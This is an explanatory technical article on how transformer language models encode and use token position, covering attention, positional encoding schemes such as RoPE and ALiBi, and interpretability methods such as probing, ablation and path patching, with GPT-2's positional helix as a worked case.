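# How transformers compute and use position: the attention heads and MLP neurons involved

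## What position means inside a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models, which predict the next token of a text, use a version of it. Earlier recurrent networks processed tokens one at a time, in order. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, and its central operation, attention, does not depend on their order unless another part of the design supplies this information. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, have identified some of the components that compute a token's position and some that use the result.

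### The parts of the network

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector is the first entry in the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and writes to it through separate linear maps, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers until some component cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at each token into logits, one score for every possible next token.

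Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Only the heads move information from one token to another. From the stream vector *x* at each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying *x* with three learned matrices, *W_Q*, *W_K* and *W_V*. For the token at position *i* it then takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token *j* it may attend to, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

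$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

*d_k* is the number of dimensions of a key, 64 in the original model. The left-hand formula is the softmax function, which ensures that all the weights are positive and sum to 1. The limit *l ≤ i* expresses the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this rule by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.

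An attention head has two separable parts. The score between tokens *i* and *j* is *x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j*, up to a scaling factor. The product *W_Qᵀ W_K* is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. For each token *j*, the head writes *W_O W_V x_j*, weighted by the attention. The product *W_O W_V* is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. A head can therefore attend to a token based entirely on position and still copy only the token's identity.

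The MLP works on one token at a time. In the original design it computes max(0, *xW₁ + b₁*)*W₂ + b₂*, with the same weights at every token. Each hidden unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector back to the stream in proportion to the result. Since a neuron's input comes only from the stream at its own token, it can respond to position only if that stream already contains information about position.

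Components in different layers interact through the stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, depending on whether the output of one head enters the query, the key or the value of a later head. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves.

### Why attention alone has no order

If a head with no mask and no information about position receives the three tokens "dog bites man", its scores at "bites" might be 2 for "dog", 0 for "bites" itself and 1 for "man". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head then outputs 0.67 times the value of "dog", plus 0.09 times that of "bites", plus 0.24 times that of "man".

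If the input is "man bites dog" instead, each word has the same embedding as before, so the queries, keys, scores and weights are also the same. The head adds the same three terms in a different order, so its output at each word does not change. The MLP then receives and returns the same vector for each word, so later layers cannot distinguish the two sentences either, and the model cannot represent who bit whom.

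Unmasked self-attention is permutation-equivariant, meaning that reordering the input reorders the output in the same way and has no other effect. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives a short proof. If a matrix *P* reorders the rows of the input *X*, the queries become *PQ* and the keys *PK*, so the table of scores *S* becomes *PSPᵀ*. The softmax is applied to each row separately, so it commutes with the reordering. Multiplying by the reordered values *PV* cancels the inner *PᵀP* and leaves *P* times the original output.

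In one training experiment, the symmetry made a model much worse at predicting hidden words. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained a RoBERTa-type model, which fills in hidden words using context from both sides and so has no causal mask. Its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is left guessing among) was 4.06 with learned position vectors and 147.18 without any position encoding.

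The causal mask breaks the symmetry. With the scores from the example, "bites" in "dog bites man" can attend only to "dog" and itself, with weights 0.88 and 0.12, while in "man bites dog" it can attend only to "man" and itself, with weights 0.73 and 0.27, so its outputs differ. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) states as a proposition that masked self-attention is not permutation-equivariant. But one masked layer still leaves much of the order unresolved. The last token of a text attends to everything before it, so swapping two earlier tokens doesn't change its first-layer output. The swap affects the last token only in the second layer, because it changes the first-layer outputs of earlier tokens.

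### How position enters

Most designs encode position explicitly instead of relying on the causal mask alone. Some add it to the residual stream, where every component can read it, and others add it only to the attention scores.

The original transformer adds a position vector *p_i* to the embedding *e_i* of the token at position *i*. Vaswani and colleagues filled this vector with sines and cosines of the position, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 × 2π tokens, and got nearly identical results with vectors learned in training. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use learned vectors, one for each position up to the maximum input length, so they have none for later positions.

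Once position is in the stream, the score of a first-layer head splits into four terms (leaving aside the normalisation that precedes each layer):

$$(e_i+p_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_j+p_j)=e_i^\top W_{QK}e_j+e_i^\top W_{QK}p_j+p_i^\top W_{QK}e_j+p_i^\top W_{QK}p_j$$

The first term compares words with words, and the last compares positions with positions. If the last term dominates, the head attends by position regardless of the text and is a positional head. Such a head can also attend by distance, even though each position vector encodes only an absolute position. For a sine and cosine pair of frequency ω, the dot product of *p_i* and *p_j* is cos(ω(*i − j*)), which depends only on the distance between the tokens and peaks when that distance is zero. If *W_QK* contains a rotation by ω*k*, the peak moves to the token *k* places back. Elhage and colleagues use this property to explain how a one-layer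 model can learn a head that attends to the previous token. Because the values come from the same stream, such a model can also copy position vectors from one token to another.

Other designs leave the embeddings unchanged and add a number to each attention score. Google's T5, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), learns 32 such numbers, each for a range of distances. The ranges widen logarithmically, and all distances beyond 128 tokens share one number. A single T5 layer therefore can't distinguish between those distances, though later layers can recover them by combining local information.

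ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", subtracts *m*(*i − j*) from the attention score, where *m* is a slope that is fixed for each head rather than learned (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021, *Train Short, Test Long*). With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. In the head with the steepest slope, the score of a token ten places back drops by 5, which divides its weight relative to the current token by about 150. In the head with the shallowest slope, the score drops by 0.04, which reduces that relative weight by about 4%. With both T5's biases and ALiBi, position affects only the attention scores, and no position vector is added to the residual stream.

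Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, also acts on the scores, by a different route. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, rotate each query and each key by an angle proportional to its position. The vectors have many dimensions, so the method splits them into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed. If *R* stands for the rotation that corresponds to one token, the score becomes

$$(R^i q_i)^\top (R^j k_j)=q_i^\top R^{\,j-i}k_j$$

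The rotation turns a query at position 7 by seven steps and a key at position 5 by five, so it changes the angle between them by two steps. The change is the same at positions 107 and 105. For a given query and key, the score therefore depends only on the distance between their positions.

RoPE does not rotate the values. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so, as Press and colleagues point out, a layer's output contains no explicit position information. Attention can still leave indirect traces of position. For example, a head that uses RoPE to attend one token back writes that token's identity into the stream. But RoPE adds no vector meaning "this is token 40". If a RoPE model stores an absolute position, its heads and neurons must have computed it. Since RoPE gives the attention scores only the distances between tokens, that computation must also use some other asymmetry, such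 as the number of earlier tokens that the mask leaves visible.

This affects how far older findings apply to newer models. Researchers traced many of the known position circuits in GPT-2, whose residual stream holds position vectors from the start. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3 and Gemma among the models that use RoPE, and *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls RoPE a core component of modern transformers. A mechanism that reads position vectors in GPT-2 cannot exist in the same form in models that use RoPE, even where the behaviour looks similar.

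The last option is to add no position encoding, an approach known as NoPE. The causal mask is then the only source of position information, and here too position reaches the residual stream only if the network computes it. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a NoPE model can in principle recover absolute position and write it into the stream. Barbero and colleagues doubt how well the proof applies in practice, because it relies on the universal approximation theorem.

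### Three senses of position

"Position" can mean three different quantities, and one sentence is enough to separate them:

> The box holds a pen, a key and a coin.

Each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, numbered from 1. The absolute position of "coin", its count from the start of the input, is 11. Its relative position, or offset, is measured from another token. When "coin" attends to "pen", at position 5, the offset is 6. The item index of "coin", its place in the list of things in the box, is 3.

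Small edits can change some of the three without changing the others. Adding "today" at the front raises the absolute position of "coin" to 12 but leaves the offset and the item index the same. If we instead write "a small key", the absolute position also rises to 12 and the offset to "pen" rises to 7, but "coin" is still the third item.

Position vectors added to the token embeddings supply absolute position, and attention biases and RoPE supply the offsets between tokens. No standard encoding supplies an item index, because the count depends on which tokens are items, and a model can determine that only from the content of the text. Elhage and colleagues mention a similar case, a head that attends to the previous verb, which is not a fixed number of tokens back.

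### What it means to claim a circuit

A claim that a model contains a circuit must specify the components, how they are connected, and the behaviour they produce. A plot showing that a head usually attends to the previous token describes that head, but doesn't show whether any later component uses its output.

The best-known example comes from the two-layer, attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues trained, and it depends on position. If the text contains A B and later A again, the model predicts B, using a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. At B, the previous-token head copies the identity of A into the residual stream. The induction head builds its key at B partly from that copy, which is a case of K-composition. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that encode A as the preceding token, so the head attends to B, and its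 OV circuit raises the logit of B.

If this account is right, the induction heads should work even on meaningless sequences. When the researchers fed the model a string of random tokens three times in a row, the heads did attend to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. The heads' weights also fit the account, since their QK and OV matrices had the strongly positive eigenvalues expected of matrices that match and copy tokens.

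Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later reported that a software bug had distorted the diagram of which heads compose with which. The corrected diagram keeps the main link, to the previous-token head, but shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The attention patterns alone would not have revealed this missing link.

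## What shows that a component carries position

When researchers say that a head or neuron carries position, they may mean that position can be decoded from the component's output, which they test by probing; that the model's predictions depend on that output, which they test by ablation and activation patching; or that the component passes position to a particular later component, which they test by path patching. A component can pass one of these tests and fail another. Some problems with these methods are specific to position.

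### Probing

To probe a component, a researcher records its output at many tokens and trains a small model, usually a linear one, to predict each token's position from that output. If the probe predicts position accurately on new text, the output contains position information. This test is easy to pass in GPT-2 because the residual stream contains a position vector from the start. A head that copies anything from a token will usually copy some trace of its position too.

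A probe can recover position from a component's output even when position accounts for almost none of the output's variance. Suppose a component writes two numbers. The first depends on the word and ranges evenly from −50 to 50, and the second is the token's position divided by 10, for positions 1 to 20. Position contributes about 0.04% of the total variance, yet a linear probe recovers it perfectly by ignoring the first number. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that, for heads in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, a 20-dimensional positional part of the output is easy to decode even if it adds little variance. The paper therefore uses a stricter measure, the share of a head's output variation that position explains when the current token's identity is held fixed.

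Even if position explains a large share of the variance, that does not show that the model uses the signal. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features responded very strongly to one particular name. Yet when Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still chose the correct name on 98% of the test prompts, and the more selective features tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56). This experiment covered only names in one small model, but position probes have the same weakness, because their training does not depend on what the rest of the network does with the information.

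### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the prediction changes. The size of the change means little without a comparison, because removing any few heads from an important layer can make predictions worse. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) chose candidate heads using a statistic of their outputs and their attention patterns, then set their outputs to zero. As controls, Xu zeroed the same number of random heads in the same layers and, separately, every head in those layers.

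One of the models, with 51 million parameters, had learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Zeroing four heads in its first layer cut its accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while zeroing four other heads in that layer made no difference. Xu trained this model six times from different random starting points, and each time different heads performed the task, so a label such as "layer 0, head 3" does not carry over to another trained model with the same design. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, Xu found that groups of three to six induction heads were necessary for copying repeated sequences.

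Activation patching leaves the component in place and replaces its output with the one it produced on a different prompt. For example, a researcher might use these two prompts:

> Clean: Alice Brown met Carol Dean. Later, Alice
>
> Corrupted: Karen Brown met Carol Dean. Later, Alice

After the clean prompt, a model with induction heads should predict "Brown". The corrupted prompt gives it little reason to prefer "Brown" to "Dean". The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Brown" minus the logit of "Dean". Suppose it is 3.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one. If the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, inserts one component's clean output and obtains a logit difference of *m*, the recovery is

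$$\text{recovery}=\frac{m-0.5}{3.0-0.5}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means it restored the clean result. The recoveries of different components need not add up to 1. In GPT-2 small, for example, Munigety measured a recovery of 1.02 for one head and a strongly negative recovery for another.

A patch of this kind shows that a head's output matters for the prediction. Every later component can read that output, so the patch does not show which of them the effect depends on.

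### Path patching

Path patching tests one connection between components at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to trace how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed it into a general formalism for claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

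In the example with Alice Brown, the sender is a previous-token head. At "Brown", it writes the identity of the token before it. The receiver is the key of an induction head in a later layer, also at "Brown". The test takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the corrupted prompt again. Hold every head at its stored corrupted output, except the previous-token head at "Brown", which gets its clean output. Let the MLPs and the normalisation steps compute their results as usual.
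3. Record the key that the induction head would compute at "Brown" under these conditions. Since all the other heads are frozen, any change in this key comes from the sender.
4. Run the corrupted prompt once more with no frozen heads, and insert the recorded key. The induction head's attention changes, and later components respond to its new output.

If the logit difference rises to 2.5, this one link recovers (2.5 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8 of the gap. The rest may depend on other previous-token heads, or on other components that read the same head's output. The link can also include MLPs between the sender and receiver, because step 2 lets them respond to the patch.

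The worked example tests whether the link can restore the behaviour when the rest of the input is corrupted. Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, inserting values from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, which tests whether the behaviour normally depends on the link. They measured how far the logit difference fell, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

A researcher can test for Q-, K- and V-composition separately by patching the same sender into only a head's query, key or value. Patching the query at one token affects only the attention from that token, while patching the key at one token affects how strongly every later token attends to it. Patching a value does not change the head's attention weights.

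In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues patched into the induction heads' keys and identified two earlier heads, head 2 of layer 2 and head 11 of layer 4 (counting from zero), that attend mainly to the previous token. They found no significant effect from patching into the induction heads' queries. Both results fit the K-composition that Elhage and colleagues described in their two-layer models. On sequences of random tokens, the same two heads attended to the previous token more than any other heads did, so the attention patterns agree with the causal test.

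*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) applied query and value patches to newer Gemma and Llama models. Each prompt was a short text about objects in boxes, including a swap between two boxes, followed by a question about one of the boxes. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

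They then replaced the attention pattern of one group of heads but left the values unchanged. When the new pattern came from a prompt whose answer was at a different place in the list of boxes, the logit of the object at that place in the original prompt rose by 6.79. When the prompts differed only in their objects, the logit of the other prompt's object rose by 0.26. The attention pattern therefore selected a place in the list and did not carry the object's identity.

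In a model with RoPE, a researcher can patch a query or key before or after the rotation, and the choice affects the result. If the researcher copies a key from position 5 to position 9 after the rotation, its attention score still reflects the query's distance to position 5. If the researcher copies it before the rotation, the model rotates it for position 9, so the patch moves only the content.

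### Prompts that align token by token

The Alice and Karen prompts have the same length, and "Brown" is the second token in both, so any part of a head's output that depends only on position is the same in both runs. Patching this part changes nothing, so the experiment cannot detect it.

The recovery of 0.8 therefore shows only that the induction head's key depends on the identity of the preceding name, not that the sender found the name by its position. A head that attended to the nearest first name would give the same result. Changing the distance would separate the two explanations. In the text "Alice van Brown", a previous-token head would write "van" at "Brown", while a first-name head would still write "Alice".

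Aligning prompts is useful when position could confound the result. Munigety built pairs of prompts that differed only in their names, so any difference between the runs came from the names and not their positions. An experiment on position instead needs to keep the words the same and change where they appear.

Wang and colleagues used both designs on a group of heads that steer the final prediction away from the repeated name. The logit difference was normally 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names in the same places. It fell to −0.99 when the replacement outputs came from prompts with the first two names swapped, which means the model now preferred the wrong name. Aligned prompts alone would have shown only the smaller effect.

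The researchers also inserted outputs from sentences with longer openings, which moved all the names to later positions. The logit difference hardly changed, going from 3.56 to 3.57. This is good evidence that the signal does not depend on absolute position, at least over the range they tried. But a longer opening changes neither the offset between the two mentions of the repeated name nor the order of the names, so the test cannot show whether the heads use an offset or an item index.

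### What an average removes

Replacing a head's output with zero is somewhat arbitrary, because later components may rely on the output's usual value. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces an output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the prompts but keeps information that is constant.

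The choice of tokens to average over matters for position. Suppose a head outputs a single number, content plus *t*, at positions *t* = 1 to 4, and the content averages 10 at every position across many prompts. The table shows one prompt under several replacements.

| | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 | *t* = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Content on this prompt | 12 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Output, content + *t* | 13 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
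| Replaced by the mean over all positions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Replaced by the mean for each position | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Output with only position removed | 14.5 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 12.5 |

Replacing this head's output with its mean over all positions removes both the content and the position signal, since every token gets the same number. If the researcher instead uses a separate mean for each position, this removes the content, but the values still rise by 1 from each token to the next, so a later component that reads position would work as before. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that this head does not supply the position signal.

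In their ablations, Wang and colleagues averaged activations separately for each token position and sentence template. They did this to preserve the grammatical information at each position, which was not part of the behaviour they were explaining. This also preserves any fixed signal of absolute position, so a head whose only function was to supply that signal would look unimportant.

To remove only position, one can subtract the component's mean output at each position and add back its overall mean, as in the last row of the table. *Positional kernels of attention heads* similarly divides keys into a fixed part for each position and a remainder that depends on content. The division is not unique, and it is useful only if the remainder represents content independently of where it occurs. In real text, some words are more common at the start of a passage than later, so the mean for position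 1 also contains some content.

Replacing a head's output with one from another prompt raises the same issue, because the replacement keeps the position signal if it comes from the same position but scrambles it if it comes from a random position.

### Backup heads

A component can matter in normal operation even if the model performs well without it. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that do most to copy the correct name to the output together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers selected eight heads that now had the largest direct effect and called them backup name mover heads. Another head, which normally works against the correct name, now slightly favoured it. The researchers suggested that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, might have caused the model to develop this compensation, but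 they did not test this.

This kind of compensation, known as self-repair, makes small ablation effects hard to interpret. If a model has two previous-token heads that can compensate for each other, removing either one may barely change the output, so removing both is a better test. Path patching can also avoid the problem if the receiver is the final residual stream, which produces the logits. Every other head is then frozen, so none can compensate, and the test measures the sender's direct effect.

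Wang and colleagues also proposed a check on whether a circuit includes the backup components that a model uses when others are removed. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the logit differences that remained. Their circuit of 26 heads achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference, and it passed this check for random sets and whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. A circuit can therefore match a model closely when no heads are removed and still omit important backups.

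### Circuits that differ between tokens

Testing every link in a model by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. The automated methods represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output into another. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once, with only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms in one software library, along with six diagnostics for the circuits they find.

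These methods commonly add up an edge's scores over all tokens, then include the edge everywhere or nowhere. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. An edge that scores +100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of 0, even though it matters at both. An edge that scores 5 at each of 30 tokens gets 150, which ranks it above an edge that scores 100 at the one token where the task depends on it.

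They measured both errors in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. For the first error, they ranked the edges with and without cancellation and compared the top 1% of each ranking. The two lists differed in 17.1% of their edges. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, and those lists differed in only 3.9% of their edges. For the second error, they ranked edges by the sum of their scores over all tokens and by their highest score at any one token. These lists differed in 17.5% of their edges, compared with 3.6% for the control.

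Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each edge a separate score at each token. The usual formula covers only edges between components at the same token, so they added edges for attention between tokens. A head at token *t* has three edges for each token it can attend to: one for that token's key, one for its value, and one for the head's own query, which the method swaps only in the score with that token's key. To score the key at token *j*, for example, the method swaps that key for its value from the other prompt, recomputes the head's output *z*, and multiplies the change by the gradient of the metric *M*:

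$$\text{score}\approx(z^{*}-z)^\top\nabla_z M,\qquad z^{*}=W_O\sum_{l\le t}A^{*}_{tl}\,v_l$$

*A\** contains the attention weights after the swap. The method recomputes the softmax exactly and approximates only the effect of the head's new output on the rest of the model. Separate scores make the graph large, with an average of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B for the task with two names.

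Scores for individual tokens are hard to average when prompts differ in length, since the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. The researchers therefore divided each prompt into labelled spans, following what they call a schema. The subject span, for example, is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another prompt. They add up the scores within each span, average these sums over all prompts and build one circuit from the result.

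The researchers wrote some schemas by hand and had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generate others. The generated schemas worked better when Claude also received a mask of the tokens that most affected the studied model's output. For the dates, the schema generated without the mask put all four digits of the first year in one span. The schema generated with the mask separated the first two digits from the last two, as the handwritten schema did. This separation matters because the studied model has to produce a two-digit ending larger than the last two digits of the first year.

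The experiments covered the name and date tasks in GPT-2 small, and the name task and a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Each task used 500 examples to find the circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. The main measure was how often the circuit predicted the same token as the full model. In every task, the position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than the circuits that ignored position, and on the date task they needed orders of magnitude fewer. Some of this reduction follows from the design, since a circuit that ignores position must include each of its edges at every token.

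Schemas only work if the spans occur in the same order in every prompt, so the researchers had to treat sentences in which the repeated name comes first separately from those in which it comes second. Wang and colleagues found the position signal by comparing these two orders, so an analysis within one schema can miss it.

Circuits can also change with input length. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave Gemma-2-2B addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits and measured the importance of every edge for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the edge rankings formed roughly five clusters, including one for numbers of equal length and one for problems with a longer first number. At a threshold of 0.4 they formed a single cluster, which suggests that all the problems share some components. Sun's graph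 does not separate tokens, so the clusters could reflect different components or the same components acting at different places.

### Interventions aimed at position

Some interventions change position more directly than a pair of ordinary prompts can. Which ones can be used depends partly on how the model encodes position. Averaging position vectors requires a model that adds them to the embeddings, and swapping rotations requires RoPE.

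Repeating one token makes the content the same everywhere, so any remaining preference in a head's attention comes from position. For first-layer heads in GPT-2 small, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* splits the exponential of each attention score into a position factor and a content factor. If all the tokens are identical, the content factor cancels, and only the position factors determine the attention weights. For example, position factors of 1, 1, 2 and 4 give weights of 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5.

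The same test can mislead in models that have no position vectors. If every token is identical, including the first, all the values in a head are identical, and any weighted average of them gives the same output. Within each layer, the residual stream is then the same at every token, so any position signal that the model normally computes from the causal mask disappears. Starting the sequence with a different token, such as a BOS token, avoids this.

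| Intervention | What it changes | What an effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging neighbouring position vectors | Nearby tokens get the same position vector | The component needs precise absolute positions |
| Repeating one token | All tokens have the same content | Any remaining differences in attention come from position |
| Editing the mask | A head can no longer attend to certain earlier tokens | The signal depends on which tokens, or how many, are visible |
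| Swapping rotary rotations | A query or key gets the rotation of another position, with its content unchanged | The head's attention depends on the offset |
| Shifting the text | Added text at the start moves all later tokens by the same amount | The component uses absolute position, if the added text itself has no effect |

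## How absolute position is stored: directions and neurons

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so from the first layer onwards the residual stream holds both the word and its position in one list of numbers. The two can share the list if they use different directions. Suppose the list had only three entries, the first two for the word and the third for position. "Cat" at position 3 might be (5, −2, 3), and "apple" at position 6 might be (1, 4, 6). A component that takes the dot product with (0, 0, 1) gets 3 and 6, whatever the words are. Trained models do not reserve separate entries for word and position this neatly, but any perpendicular directions work in the same way.

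### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position vectors of 768 numbers each. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, shows that three directions account for about 90% of the variance among them. Along these three directions, the vectors form a helix. Successive positions wind around a circle while also moving along an axis. A simplified version is

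$$p_t=(\cos\omega t,\ \sin\omega t,\ ct)$$

where *t* is the position, ω sets how fast the curve turns and *c* how fast it rises. The first two numbers behave like a sine and cosine pair in the original transformer, in that one fixed rotation moves every position forward by the same number of tokens. On their own they would repeat after each turn, and the third number tells the turns apart. A straight line could also separate the positions, but points on a line through the origin differ only in length and sign, and the normalisation before each layer removes most differences in length. This may be why training produces a curve, but it is a conjecture.

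The real helix is less regular. The vectors for the first and last positions lie off the curve, and those for roughly the first hundred positions spread partly into other directions. OpenAI's small, medium and large GPT-2 models all have a helix, as do five versions that Stanford researchers retrained, although the Stanford curves are rougher and have more turns. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model, the shape is much less clear.

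The helix hardly interferes with the token embeddings. About 30 directions capture nearly all of the position vectors, mostly ones where the token embeddings vary least. The strongest position directions also use only about 40 of the stream's 768 entries, similar to the example with a reserved entry.

Learned position vectors are not always this simple. A model's design and training affect how compact its position code is. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained small six-layer models to fill in hidden words. In a model that added learned position vectors to the embeddings as usual, the top two directions held only 23.4% of the variance. In a modified model, with a separate 48-number stream for absolute position and a learned bias for distance, the top two held 94.1%.

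### Separating position from content

After the first layer, no table of position vectors describes the stream, because heads and MLPs have added their own outputs. The position signal then has to be estimated from activations. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this by averaging. They collect the stream vector *h* at one layer for *C* texts of *T* tokens each and split every vector into four parts:

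$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\text{pos}_t+\text{ctx}_c+\text{resid}_{c,t}$$

$$\mu=\frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t}h_{c,t},\qquad \text{pos}_t=\frac{1}{C}\sum_c h_{c,t}-\mu,\qquad \text{ctx}_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_{c,t}-\mu$$

The global mean μ is the same for every token. The position part is the average over all texts at one position, minus μ, and the context part is the average over one text, minus μ. The remainder is what is left after subtracting these three, and it includes most information about the individual token.

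Two texts with two tokens each are enough to show the arithmetic, with a single number in place of each vector:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Text average | Context part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text A | 4 | 10 | 7 | −2 |
| Text B | 6 | 16 | 11 | +2 |
| Position average | 5 | 13 | 9 | |
| Position part | −4 | +4 | | |

The global mean is 9. For text B at position 2, the mean and the two parts add up to 9 + 4 + 2 = 15, while the actual value is 16, so the remainder is 1. For text A at position 2, they add up to 11, and the remainder is −1. The remainders are not zero because moving from position 1 to position 2 adds 6 in text A and 10 in text B, and a single position part cannot represent an effect that depends on the text.

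The four parts always add up exactly to the original vector, so a good fit is guaranteed. We can learn more from how large the position part is and whether it has a simple structure. Song and Zhong applied the method to four pretrained models. The table shows their results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, averaged across layers.

| Model | Position encoding | Estimated dimensions of position part | Relative size | Cosine with context part |
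|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 (124M) | Learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM (560M) | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The number of dimensions counts all directions that stand out from noise, so it is higher than the three that hold most of the variance in GPT-2's position vectors. Relative size compares the position part along its strongest direction with the whole stream (minus μ) along its own strongest direction, and is not a share of variance. A value near 1, as in GPT-2's early layers, means position accounts for the largest single pattern in the stream.

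Song and Zhong describe position and context as nearly orthogonal in all these models, though this holds best for GPT-2 and BERT. They expect random directions to have a cosine of about 0.1, and the values for BLOOM and Llama 2 are higher. Llama 2's value on WikiText was 0.32.

The relative size at each layer shows where the position signal comes from. In GPT-2 it is 1.00 at the input, still 0.97 after eight layers, and 0.08 after the last layer, where the stream is used only to predict the next token. BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vectors to their embeddings, but they still build up some absolute position in the stream. Their values are just 0.01 and 0.04 at the input, and both are about 0.14 after one layer. In BLOOM the value keeps rising through the early layers, to 0.34 after five, while in Llama 2 it stays near 0.15.

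When Song and Zhong fed BLOOM sequences of random tokens, the position part kept a similar curved shape and about the same number of dimensions, so the words that typically appear at each position do not explain the curve.

They also prove a link between the smoothness of the curve and its small number of dimensions. Let *G* be the table of cosines between every pair of position parts. If the differences of order *m* in *G* stay bounded, combinations of *k* slow cosine waves approximate *G* with an error of at most a constant times (8*k*)^−*m*. With five waves and *m* = 2, this factor is 1/1,600. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for more than 99% of the table's energy (the sum of its squared frequency coefficients).

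Smoothness seems to depend on the training data. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer only on addition problems, its table of cosines had sharp breaks, and the ten lowest frequencies explained only about half of the energy. Neighbouring positions tend to play similar roles in ordinary prose, but in "37 + 58 =" moving one character can take you from units to tens or from one number to the next, so neighbouring positions may need very different vectors.

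### How early layers rewrite the signal

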